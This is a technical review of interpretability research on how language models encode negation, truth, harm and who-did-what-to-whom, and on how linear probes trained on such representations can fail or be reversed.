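Other training methods changed the model's answer at similar or higher rates, but they had drawbacks. Penalizing the original answer left only 54 to 58% of the new answers in the right category. Training on specific alternatives kept new answers in the right category but made the model repeat the same few.

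The remedy worked less well when the model's favourite answer was also the original one. The rate of change rose from 34.2% to 40.2% in those cases and from 53.2% to 67.1% in the others. An overall rate should fall between the rates for the two groups, but the reported overall rates, 85.0% and 96.6%, are higher than any of these. The two sets of figures must select or weight the questions differently, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

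The evaluation also checked only whether the answer changed, not whether it was true. That is reasonable for a negated statement about the capital of Spain, which nearly any other city would make true. But a changed answer doesn't show that the trained model would draw the right conclusion from "The patient did not consent."

### Comparing the accounts

Zhou and colleagues find that "not" first joins the words it applies to and reaches the last position only in the middle layers. *How Language Models Compute Negation*, presented at the same 2026 conference, reports the same order for factual statements in Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Negation first merges with information about the relation, such as "capital of", and later layers then attend less to the subject, such as "Spain", so the model does not finish an answer and then flip it in a late layer.

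Zhou and colleagues attribute negation errors to separate late attention heads that counteract a sound negation mechanism, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to the weakness of the mechanism itself. The two explanations are compatible, since a correction can fail because it is small or because the opposing effect is strong. Both fit the finding that "not" nearly always shifts the scores in the right direction but often not far enough.

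They also differ on the balance between suppression and construction, perhaps because of the questions they used. "Not a gas" has obvious alternatives that a model can construct. "Not the capital of Spain" has none, so the model can only suppress "Madrid" and give another city it tends to produce. For concepts such as consent, a model could do either. "Did not consent" might lead it to construct "refused", which is again too narrow, because an unconscious patient neither consents nor refuses.

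The two groups also read the human evidence differently. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Zuanazzi and colleagues in support of construction. The mouse movements in that study fit construction better, but the weakened brain signals are closer to suppression. Yoon and colleagues contrast models with people, who on the classical account first represent the affirmative meaning and then use it to work out what to exclude. This contrast is tentative because neither group gave people and models the same task.

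People and Llama may process negation in a different order. The mouse movements suggest that people start from the affirmative meaning. In Llama, information from "not" reaches the negated word by layer 4, and the strongest pull towards the affirmative answer comes later, around layer 17. The comparison is loose because layers are not moments in time.

### When "not" has no effect: image search

Models that match images with text encode "not" but can't apply it. CLIP turns an image into one vector and a caption into another. The dot product of the two vectors, called the similarity score, measures how well they match. A search for "no dog" ranks images by this score.

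Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, found that CLIP ranked images almost identically for queries such as "a dog" and "no dog", with a rank correlation of 0.94 across object categories. For the negated queries, an image without the object outranked an image with it only 11% of the time (chance is 50%). Five versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained further, most of them to handle negation, scored between 9% and 19%.

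The caption vectors do contain information about negation. Adding "not" changes a caption's vector by about 31% of its length, and the changes for different objects have an average cosine of 0.62. In 70% of cases, ranking images by this change alone put an image without the object first. But in the full score, the object's direction has more effect than the change.

A shared direction for "not" could not solve the problem anyway. Let c be the vector for "dog", n a fixed vector for "not", and v the vector for an image. The score for "no dog" is then

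v·(c + n) = v·c + v·n.

The term v·c still raises the scores of images with dogs. The term v·n ranks images in the same order whatever object the caption mentions, so it can't pick out images without dogs in particular. Alshehri and colleagues confirmed that the useful information is specific to each object. They took the part of each object's negated caption that was perpendicular to that object's own direction and used it for a different object. This part ranked images correctly 65% of the time with the right object, but only 51% of the time, or chance, with the wrong one.

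Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Know-Thy-Not* for why training doesn't fix this. Here β is how far the caption's vector extends along the direction for "dog", and α is how far an image's vector does. They assume that α is positive if the image contains a dog and zero otherwise. If two pictures of a cat differ only in an added dog, then for the caption "a cat without a dog", the score of the picture without the dog minus the score of the other is −αβ. The caption therefore matches the correct picture better only if β is negative.

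Training moves the caption's vector towards the vectors of images that match it. None of these images contains a dog, so their component along "dog", α, is zero, and the caption's component, β, has no effect on the match. Since the caption's vector has a fixed length, a nonzero β would leave less length for the components that do affect the match, so the best value of β is zero. A negative β would lower the score of images with dogs, but a β of zero does not.

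This argument covers only half of the training, which also moves captions away from images that don't match them. If those images often showed a cat with a dog, β could become negative. A single vector can also represent rejection, since "cat" minus "dog" has a negative β. *SpaceVLM* (2025) similarly builds a vector that points to the middle of the region near the wanted concept but not near the unwanted one. The obstacle is therefore how these models learn, not their use of a single vector.

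Handling negation outside the model works well. Alshehri and colleagues used CLIP only to estimate the probability p that an image contains an object, such as a dog, and scored "no dog" as 1 − p. Images without the object ranked first 89% of the time. Kim and colleagues subtracted a penalty when they detected the unwanted object in an image. On a test in which every image contains the wanted object and some also contain the unwanted one, this raised CLIP's average precision from 63.2 to 82.8. Removing the unwanted direction from the caption, which sets β to zero, reached 73.2.

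Steering the text network's activations also helps. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, found a direction that separates captions from their negated versions with at least 99% accuracy at layer 4. Pushing the activations along this direction in every layer raised the share of correct top results from 44.9% to 54.3%. A shared direction can help because later layers can still combine it with the object.

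Networks that match sounds with text have the same weakness. In *The Sound of Absence*, a 2026 study of two such models, negating a sound changed one model's text vector only 12% as much as replacing the sound with another.

### Is "not" one reusable operator?

The opening section's definition of composition requires a single rule for negation, and adding a fixed vector in the middle layers of Gemma 3 12B comes fairly close to one. In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues provide further evidence from Gemma 2 27B, using made-up words so that the model could not rely on facts about real things. A small set of features in layer 10 responded to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", and changing these features reversed the model's logical conclusion. This suggests that the features represent negation in general rather than a particular word.

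But the fixed vector only marks a concept as negated. Later components determine how the negation affects the answer, and these are less general. Yoon and colleagues identified the 256 most important neurons for each type of question, and on average only 21.5% of these were also among the 256 most important overall. The alternatives that the neurons promote also depend on the category and on which answers the model favours.

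An auditor who finds the marker at the word "consent" therefore knows that the model represents the negation, but not that its verdict will reflect it. The auditor could remove the negation direction from "The patient did not consent" and check whether the verdict changes. A change would show that the negation affects this verdict, but the result might not hold for "The user was not misled", where different components may have to act on the marker.

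## Probes for truth and harm when a statement is negated

A probe can misclassify a negated statement even when the model represents it correctly. In the worst case, the probe separates true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly but swaps the labels. Researchers have studied this mostly with probes for truth, because they can write thousands of simple statements whose truth nobody disputes and then insert "not". The cause has little to do with truth itself, so a probe for harm or consent could fail in the same way.

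### Truth directions

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that these classifiers failed on statements containing "not", which suggested that the classifiers had learned something only correlated with truth. Marks and Tegmark studied the question again in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), using very simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France".

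In the larger Llama 2 models, true and false statements of each kind formed clearly separate groups. Linear probes also worked across topics. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

The probes might have been detecting likely text rather than truth. True affirmative statements are usually likely, and for the Spanish words the correlation between truth and the model's own probability was 0.95. For the negated versions it was −0.89, because the most likely continuation of "The Spanish word 'carne' does not mean" is the word's actual meaning, which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained a probe to tell likely from unlikely text. It did worse than chance on some of the statements where truth and likelihood conflict, so the truth probes must have been detecting something other than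 likelihood.

But the direction that separated true from false differed between affirmative and negated statements. For statements about cities in the 13-billion-parameter model, the two directions were opposite in the early layers, roughly at right angles around layer 12, and aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the model also represents how closely two things are associated, such as Paris and France. Close association goes with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

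*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a model trained to predict text would represent truth. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so recognizing a falsehood helps to predict what comes next. A one-layer network trained on such text first memorized individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false.

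### How a probe gets reversed

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements with two directions. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let the polarity p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything else in the activation,

x = t·G + t·p·P.

The general truth direction, G, separates true from false in both affirmative and negated statements. A second direction, P, also separates them, but its sign flips under negation. Suppose G and P are at right angles.

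In affirmative statements p is always +1, so the activation is t(G + P) and a probe trained on them points along G + P. For a negated statement the activation is t(G − P), and the probe reads

t(G − P)·(G + P) = t(|G|² − |P|²).

If G has length 1 and P has length 1.2, this is −0.44t, so the probe is reversed:

| Statement | t | p | t·p | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | 2.44 |
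| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 | −2.44 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.44 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.44 |

The product t·p is +1 whenever the statement pairs a city with its actual country, whether or not it contains "not". P therefore behaves just like the association feature that Marks and Tegmark suggested.

The lengths also account for the changing angles between layers. The cosine between the truth direction for affirmative statements, G + P, and the one for negated statements, G − P, is

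(|G|² − |P|²) / (|G|² + |P|²).

This value is close to −1 when P is much longer than G, 0 when they are equally long, and close to +1 when G is much longer. If a model starts with associations and gradually computes truth, the two directions should start out opposite, become perpendicular, and end up aligned, as they did in Llama 2.

Including negated statements in the training data fixes this. If a share q of the training statements is affirmative, a probe that points from the average false statement to the average true one points along G + (2q − 1)P. With the lengths above, the probe has the correct sign on negated statements if just over 15% of the training statements are negated. If half are negated, P cancels out and the probe points along G alone.

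Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on this idea. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025), it fits one direction for truth, using both affirmative and negated statements, and another that separates affirmative from negated statements. It classifies each statement using only its projections onto these two directions, and the second projection lets it correct for any constant shift caused by "not". The classifier was 94% accurate both on simple statements and on 52 realistic scenarios in which a model might lie. Ordinary logistic regression was 79% accurate on the same scenarios.

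### The layer and the model's training matter

Bürger and colleagues analysed one layer of each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. They measured performance by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that every false statement gets a higher reading than every true one.

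In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities scored close to 0 on the negated versions. By layer 8 they were nearly perfect on affirmative statements, so testing on those alone would not have revealed the problem. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

The shares of the two directions changed across layers as the algebra predicts. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and G for about 9%. If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths, the cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions is about −0.62. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had chosen, the shares were equal at about 33%. After that, G had the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a permanent feature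 of how it represents truth.

They also say that the early probes mainly capture polarity, but this can't be quite right. Every statement in the training set had the same polarity, so a probe for polarity alone could not have distinguished the true statements from the false ones. The early probes more likely capture association.

Training beyond text prediction also affects how probes read negated statements. *Represented but misread* (2026) measures the gap between a probe's average readings of true and false statements in standard deviations, with a negative value when false statements score higher. For probes trained on simple statements and tested on negated ones, the gap was −1.28 in the base version of OLMo 2 and −1.43 in that of Apertus, another open model. After fine-tuning on example answers, the same kind of probe gave +0.69 for OLMo 2 and +3.05 for Apertus.

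A probe trained to find the truth of the negated statements separated true from false perfectly, so the base models did contain that information. But OLMo 2's own answers distinguished true from false only weakly (0.80), and those of Apertus were reversed (−0.88). The models may have been answering from the association direction, although nobody has checked whether their answers match it statement by statement. If they do, a reversed probe would predict the model's answers well despite being a poor guide to the truth.

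### XORs with unrelated properties

The product t·p is, up to sign, the exclusive or (XOR) of truth and polarity. Samuel Marks found that models also represent XORs of unrelated properties, as in the earlier example of "true" and "banana", so adding negated statements may not be enough to fix a probe. In another experiment, Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the statements about cities and "Bob:" in front of the rest. A linear probe on Llama 2 13B could detect whether a statement had exactly one of two features, the "Alice:" prefix and the word *not*.

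This can make a probe fail. Let a be the concept of interest and b any unrelated property, each +1 or −1, and suppose the activation contains a·A + a·b·X. If b is always +1 in the training data, the probe points along A + X. When b changes to −1, the reading changes from a(|A|² + |X|²) to a(|A|² − |X|²). If A and X are equally long, the new reading is zero and the probe does no better than chance. The failure comes from a property that never varied in training and that nobody thought about. Preventing it would require training data that varies in every property the model represents.

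Linear probes often carry over to new kinds of text, probably because most XOR directions are short. If A has length 1 and X has length 0.3, changing b lowers the probe's reading only from 1.09 to 0.91. Marks's results fit this explanation. A probe for truth trained on statements that began with "Alice:" worked on those that began with "Bob:", but one trained on affirmative statements did not carry over well to negated ones. Combining truth with negation is useful for processing text, unlike combining truth with the speaker's name.

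The same reasoning suggests that an auditor testing a probe for harm should worry about properties such as intention. Whether an act was intended affects how people describe and judge the harm it caused, so a model may well represent the combination of harm and intention strongly. A probe for harm trained only on deliberate acts could then respond to accidental harm too weakly or even in the wrong direction. An XOR term also violates the condition that Uselis and colleagues proved necessary for perfect generalization, because the change in activation from adding one concept then depends on whether the other is present.

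It is unclear how common such XORs are. In the comments on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a reader described a similar experiment on another model, where the two properties were "Alice" or "Bob" and the sentiment of product reviews. The probes reached over 90% on each property but at most 75% on the XOR, which a probe can reach without any XOR direction. The original city datasets were also small, with 1,500 statements of each polarity and 5,120 numbers in each activation, and some of the accuracies in the post were far below chance. Marks attributed these to how the statements were split between training and testing, and they disappeared in a larger experiment with 10,000 texts.

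A reader of *Truth is Universal* raised the same worry about the general truth direction, G. It might be a mixture that includes, for example, the XOR of "true" and "in French", in which case it could fail on French text. Bürger replied that this can't be ruled out, since nobody can test every possible change. But G had been fitted to simple statements on a few topics, all ending in a full stop, and it still worked reasonably well on new topics, new types of statement, other punctuation and the realistic lying scenarios. This is good evidence against a large XOR with any of the properties that changed, but little evidence about properties that stayed the same.

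### Does the failure lie in the probe or the model?

Levinstein and Herrmann had blamed the probes for failing on negated statements. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the models are responsible. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions:

| Model | Topics on which the probes carried over to negation |
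|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

In the better models, the type of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues also checked that the probes weren't creating the distinction. When they replaced Llama 3.1 8B's weights with random ones, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

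The table probably exaggerates how consistent the larger models are, because Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which requires only that G be slightly longer than P. They also used only one layer of each model. For Llama 3.1 8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so a later layer might have given a better result.

Bao and colleagues then tested conjunctions and disjunctions in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on single statements also worked on "both A and B" and "A or B" for every topic, though they worked less well on disjunctions for three topics. Poulis and colleagues also found that probes trained on single statements about cities transferred well to conjunctions of two such statements.

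These results are weaker evidence of composition than they seem. Even if the model never combines the two halves of a statement, a probe that just adds up their truth values would get an AUROC of 1 for both conjunctions and disjunctions. True conjunctions, which have two true halves, would get higher readings than false ones, and false disjunctions, which have two false halves, would get lower readings than true ones. Even a probe that read only the second half of each conjunction would get an AUROC of 0.83 if the three kinds of false conjunction were equally common.

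A better test would use compound sentences with exactly one true half. "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Spain" is false, while "Paris is in France or Dortmund is in Spain" is true. The sum of the halves' truth values is the same in both sentences, so a probe can classify both correctly only if the activation reflects the difference between "and" and "or".

Poulis and colleagues tested probes on counting statements, which are harder to get right by adding up truth values. An example is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. Probes worked for lists of two cities, where the model can just check that both are in the country. With three or more, performance dropped sharply, even for probes trained on the same kind of statement. Asking "Is the following correct?" before a statement also produced truth directions that had little in common with those for the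 bare statements, although different ways of asking produced similar directions.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

The algebra assumes that every statement is true or false, so negating a false statement makes a true one. "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" is neither, because both places are invented, and inserting "not" doesn't make it true. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, examined how such statements affect a truth probe in 16 open models. Their data included affirmative and negated statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words.

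Researchers trained a probe to tell true statements from all others. They then relabelled as true one group of statements that are neither true nor false, retrained the probe on the same activations, and counted how many of its judgements changed. Relabelling statements about invented words and places changed up to 40% of the judgements. Relabelling statements about well-known fiction, such as the location of Gotham City, changed at most 8.2%.

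The 40% came from word definitions, where the dataset has 3,500 statements about invented words and only 2,469 true ones. Labelling so many new examples as true makes a large change less surprising, but group size can't be the whole explanation, because relabelling the 2,448 fictional statements in the same dataset had much less effect. Dies and colleagues suggest that familiarity explains the difference. The models seem to represent well-known fiction separately from fact, but they don't represent unfamiliar things in a consistent way.

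Someone building a probe for consent faces a similar choice of labels. They can label unconscious patients as "did not consent" or leave them out of the training data. This choice could change the direction the probe finds, and therefore its readings for ordinary cases. Training the probe both ways would show how many readings change.

### Harmful and safe statements

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) studied harm rather than truth in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They wrote matched pairs of harmful and safe statements and tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. In one dataset of 622 pairs, many of the safe statements address the same topic in different words. For example, "Women are too emotional to lead" is paired with "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In another dataset of 625 pairs, the two statements in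 each pair differ only by a negation.

The second dataset is balanced so that the word "not" barely predicts harm. It appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, because some harmful statements are denials of something decent. A probe that only detected "not" would be right about 53% of the time.

Sadiekh and colleagues used a method that needs no labels. They added "Yes" or "No" to each statement and trained a probe so that its readings for the two versions, each between 0 and 1, added up to about 1 without both being 0.5. From these readings they calculated how well the probe separated the harmful from the safe statements, and how far it contradicted itself:

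CI = p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No).

This contradiction index is 0 if the probe fully accepts one statement of a pair and fully rejects the other. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement has an index of 0.5.

In most layers, the probes did not separate the statements well. Accuracy reached 75% in 28% of the layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, but in only 1.6% of the layers in smaller models. In the large-model layers that reached 75%, the median contradiction index was 0.41, not far below the 0.5 of an uninformative probe. An index of 0.41 corresponds to readings of about 0.71 for one statement and 0.29 for its opposite.

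As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless marker "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, while the difference between reworded and negated pairs was only 0.07. The replacement made little difference in models that had not separated the pairs. The probes in the better models therefore responded to the negation and not just to an extra word.

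However, "ttt" is also unlike ordinary text, which alone could disturb the activations. Zhou and colleagues' comparison word, "indeed", would be a cleaner replacement because it removes the negation but leaves a normal sentence.

The harmful and safe statements are also not balanced for truth. The harmful ones are mostly false stereotypes and the safe ones are mostly true, so a probe for truth could be mistaken for a probe for harm. Separating the two would require statements that are true but dangerous, such as accurate instructions for making a poison, and others that are false but harmless.

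### Controls for three common faults

A probe may learn a combination of properties instead of the concept, such as truth times polarity (t·p) instead of truth (t). This happens when the other property never varies in the training data. To control for this, researchers can vary that property and report the results separately for each combination of the two. An average can hide a complete reversal, because if 90% of the test statements are affirmative, a probe that gets all of them right and every negated one wrong is still 90% accurate.

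A probe's training data doesn't need negated statements about every topic. When Marks and Tegmark added negated statements about cities to the training data, accuracy improved mainly on negated statements about Spanish words. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on a larger scale. Some probes failed when trained on one kind of truthfulness and tested on another, but a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. A probe's failure to transfer to another kind of truthfulness therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a general truth direction.

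A probe may also detect a word or context that happens to correlate with the concept. Balancing the word across the two classes or replacing it with a neutral one tests for this. Removing the word's direction from the activations is not enough to rule it out. When Marks subtracted the average activation for each polarity (affirmative or negated), a linear probe could no longer detect "not" but could still detect XORs involving "not".

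Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, developed a control for context by placing a premise before each statement and measuring how the probe's truth reading changed. A relevant premise, such as "December is during the winter for New York", may reasonably change the reading for a statement about when the days there are shortest. An unrelated premise, or one made of random letters, should not change the reading, but it often did in Llama 2 and OLMo models.

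Negating a sentence may deny only part of it. "Four children are not playing in some water" still suggests that there are four children, so Schouten and colleagues denied the whole description by saying that it was "incorrect". A test set for "The assistant did not mislead the user on purpose" would also need to make clear what is denied, because the sentence could mean that the assistant misled the user by accident or that it didn't mislead the user at all.

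A probe may detect information that the model doesn't use, so a causal intervention is needed as a control. Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the activations for false statements about Spanish words and measured how far this shifted the model's output towards "true". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the output favoured "true" as strongly as it did for true statements. In Llama 2 13B, the direction found by logistic regression on city statements scored 0.13. The direction from the mean activation for false city statements to the mean for true ones scored 0.77, although both probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Adding negated city statements to the training data raised the scores to 0.33 and 0.85.

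Pushing a model along a general direction may not have the expected effect, even if a probe can read that direction. Ying and colleagues found that pushing Llama 3.3 70B along directions specific to one kind of truth made it more confident in correct answers, but pushing it along the general truth direction made its performance slightly worse.

But an effect on the output doesn't prove that a direction represents truth, either. The difference between average likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 in Marks and Tegmark's intervention, nearly as high as the truth direction from city statements, even though it predicted truth poorly. They intervened only on affirmative statements, for which likely and true nearly coincide. Negated statements would separate the two. Pushing a false statement such as "The Spanish word 'carne' does not mean 'meat'" towards truth should make the model label it true,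 but pushing it towards likelihood should not, because the statement is already likely despite being false.

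## Relations and who did what to whom

If a model represented "The assistant misled the user" by adding the directions for its three concepts, "The user misled the assistant" would have the same sum, and no probe of any kind could tell the two apart. Order doesn't matter in a conjunction, because by set logic "harmful and intended" means the same as "intended and harmful". A relation has roles, and its meaning depends on what fills each one, called the filler. In linguistics, the agent is the role of whoever acts, and the patient is the role of whoever is acted on.

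Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a duck perched on a capybara, which has the same sum as a capybara perched on a duck. Conjunctions have the same problem when a text describes more than one thing. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that a list of the features "red", "green", "apple" and "pear" leaves open which fruit has which colour. Likewise, a report of a harmful accident and a harmless deliberate act has the same sum as a report of a deliberate harm and a harmless accident.

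### Four ways to represent roles

The simplest remedy is to give every pairing of filler and role its own direction. "The assistant misled the user" then activates "assistant as agent" and "user as patient", and the reversed sentence activates "user as agent" and "assistant as patient". Someone searching for features would find four directions with clear meanings. But nothing connects "assistant as agent" with "assistant as patient", so the model would have to learn each one separately, like entries in the lookup table that the definition of composition was meant to exclude.

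A model could instead produce the role-specific directions by a rule. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a scheme with one matrix per role:

r = Ax + By,

where x is the agent's vector and y is the patient's. Suppose "assistant" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "user" is (0, 1, 0, 0). Let A leave a vector unchanged, and let B move its first two numbers to the last two places. "The assistant misled the user" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), while the reversed sentence becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). (The vector for "misled" is the same in both, so it can be left out.) The first number is now 1 only if the assistant is the agent.

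Attention heads do something similar, since each head multiplies the information it copies by a fixed matrix. If models use this scheme, a feature search will find two directions for every concept, one for each role. Wattenberg and Viégas call them echoes. An auditor who didn't know about B might label both "assistant" and miss the difference. Echoes could also explain why the best direction for reading a concept is sometimes a poor one for changing behaviour. For example, a probe for toxic content might find the echo that records whether the *previous* word was toxic. If the next word depends more on the toxicity of the current word, subtracting the echo would have little effect.

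In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed giving each role a vector as well. The tensor product of a filler and a role multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid. The grids for all the pairs in a sentence are then added. Let "assistant" be (1, 0), "user" (0, 1), "agent" (1, 1) and "patient" (1, −1):

| Sentence | First row of the sum | Second row of the sum | Reading for "agent" |
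|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misled the user | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | (1, 0), the assistant |
| The user misled the assistant | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | (0, 1), the user |

We can find the agent by multiplying each entry in a row by the matching entry in the agent vector, adding the products, and dividing by 2, the squared length of the agent vector. For the first sentence, the two rows give (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), the vector for "assistant".

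Two vectors of 4,096 numbers would produce a grid of almost 17 million numbers, so a language model would have to compress it. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a version that passes the grid through a linear map, which could compress it. For any one role, the result is still a fixed matrix applied to the filler, as in the previous scheme, but the matrix now depends on the role vector, so similar roles get similar matrices.

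Wattenberg and Viégas found mixed evidence for tensor products in trained networks. A study of CLIP was largely negative, and one of recurrent networks was more positive. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) adopts the hypothesis that network representations have a tensor product structure and reports that tensor products can approximate them. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* suggests that directions that look separate may be parts of one tensor product structure.

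A feature search would have trouble finding all the features that tensor products create. If any of 1,000 concepts can bind to any other, there are a million possible directions, and most of the pairings are too rare to show up in a sample of text. Wattenberg and Viégas call such undiscovered features dark matter. A search might find "assistant as deceiver" but miss "landlord as deceiver", even though the model handles both by the same rule.

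A model can also leave the fillers where they are and store a reference to them, like a pointer in a computer program. In "The assistant misled the user", the assistant is word 2 and the user is word 5, so the model could record "agent: word 2, patient: word 5". The record would be the same for "The user misled the assistant", because only the words at those positions have changed. An auditor therefore couldn't tell the two sentences apart by comparing their records. In a related scheme, the model marks things that belong together with a shared tag. The tags can be arbitrary as long as they match, so someone searching for meaningful features could miss them.

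### Sentence similarity in people and models

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared how much roles affect the similarity of sentences for people and in models. They wrote 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author", and several variants of each. "The author was saved by the lawyer" keeps the roles but changes the grammatical form, while "The author saved the lawyer" keeps the form but reverses the roles. For 24 of the 94 sets, 120 people rated how similar the variants were to the originals. For the models, the researchers measured the cosine between the activations for each variant and its original, usually taken at the final full stop. The four models were BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 (7B) and Persimmon (8B), none trained beyond predicting text.

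People rated the passive sentence as much more similar to the original than the role reversal was. They rated it about as similar as "The attorney rescued the writer", which keeps the roles and the form. The role reversal shared every word with the original, but seemed no closer to it than a sentence that changed the roles, the form and the words.

All four models showed the opposite pattern. In an estimated 77 to 91% of sentence sets for Llama 2 and 95 to 100% for BERT, the role reversal was closer to the original than the passive was. So an auditor searching for cases of "the assistant misled the user" by activation similarity would tend to retrieve "the user misled the assistant" before "the user was misled by the assistant".

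But overall similarity shows only what dominates an activation. The passive adds "was" and "by", and a model trained to predict text is likely to represent grammatical form strongly because it helps with prediction. Roles could still be encoded in a small part of the activation, as spatial relations were in the test of "above" and "left".

Denning and colleagues looked for such a part in a second experiment, using 1,200 sentences about someone giving something to someone else. The sentences took 12 forms, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". They subtracted one sentence's activations from another's and trained a linear classifier to detect from the difference whether the man and the woman had the same roles in both sentences. They trained it on ten forms and tested it on the other two. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, where chance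 is 50%. A middle layer of GPT-2 gave the best result, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which forms were held out.

The task may have been too hard for a linear classifier. Deciding whether two sentences have the *same* roles is an XOR-type problem, which linear classifiers handle badly even when each sentence's roles are easy to decode. Asking whether the man was the giver in a single sentence would have been a fairer test.

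The classifier did better with attention weights. Denning and colleagues tested these only in BERT, where a word's representation can depend on later words as well as earlier ones. The best head reached 79%, and accuracy barely changed with the number of grammatical differences between the sentences. In that head, attention from the verb was stronger to the agent than to the patient in most sentence forms. For comparison, 70.3% of people rated a pair with the same roles as more similar than a pair with reversed roles. People would surely do better if asked directly who gave the milk.

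Learning to predict text seems to teach models something about roles. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four very small models from scratch, then froze their layers and trained a simple readout to mark the words that answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" The marked words overlapped with the correct words by 36 to 45%, compared with 24 to 26% for networks with untrained layers. Training the whole network on the task raised the overlap to between 45 and 66%.

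### Roles in newer models

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested three much larger models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. Their motivating example was a monitor that has to distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model". They used 2,400 sentences about three pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse, and varied who acted, who was mentioned first and the grammatical form. They then tested whether a probe could detect from one activation whether a given person was the agent.

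| Where the probe reads, and on which pairs | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of sentence, pairs seen in training | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| End of sentence, new pair | 28.3% | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| At the person's own word, new pair | 59.4% | 64.4% | 60.1% |

The first row shows that a linear probe can read the roles from the activations almost perfectly. The other rows show that these probes hardly generalize. A probe trained on doctors, nurses, teachers and students did worse than chance on drivers and passengers. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the probing setup, since it happened with every part of the activation they tried. When a probe reads the activations at the end of a sentence, the label means "the doctor acted" for one pair and "the driver acted" for another, so the probe may have had nothing general to learn. When it reads them at the word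 for the person, the label means "this person acted" for every pair, and the probes there did only slightly better than chance.

An auditor needs a probe that works on nouns it wasn't trained on. If the activation for "agent" combined with every filler by the same rule, a probe trained on a few nouns should do this. The near-perfect scores in the first row are not evidence of such a rule, though an experiment with only three pairs of nouns can't rule one out.

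In two of the three models, the probes were also more accurate than the model's own answers. When Dawlah and colleagues asked who had acted, Qwen was right 79.0% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 88.3%, while probes read the roles from their activations with 98.9% and 97.5% accuracy. Gemma 3 27B answered slightly more accurately than its probe. In one worked example, a model was less certain about a passive sentence than an active one. After "The doctor treated the lawyer", it gave "doctor" a probability of 99.4% as the one who treated someone. After "The doctor was treated by the lawyer", it correctly favoured "lawyer" but still gave "doctor" 26.7%.

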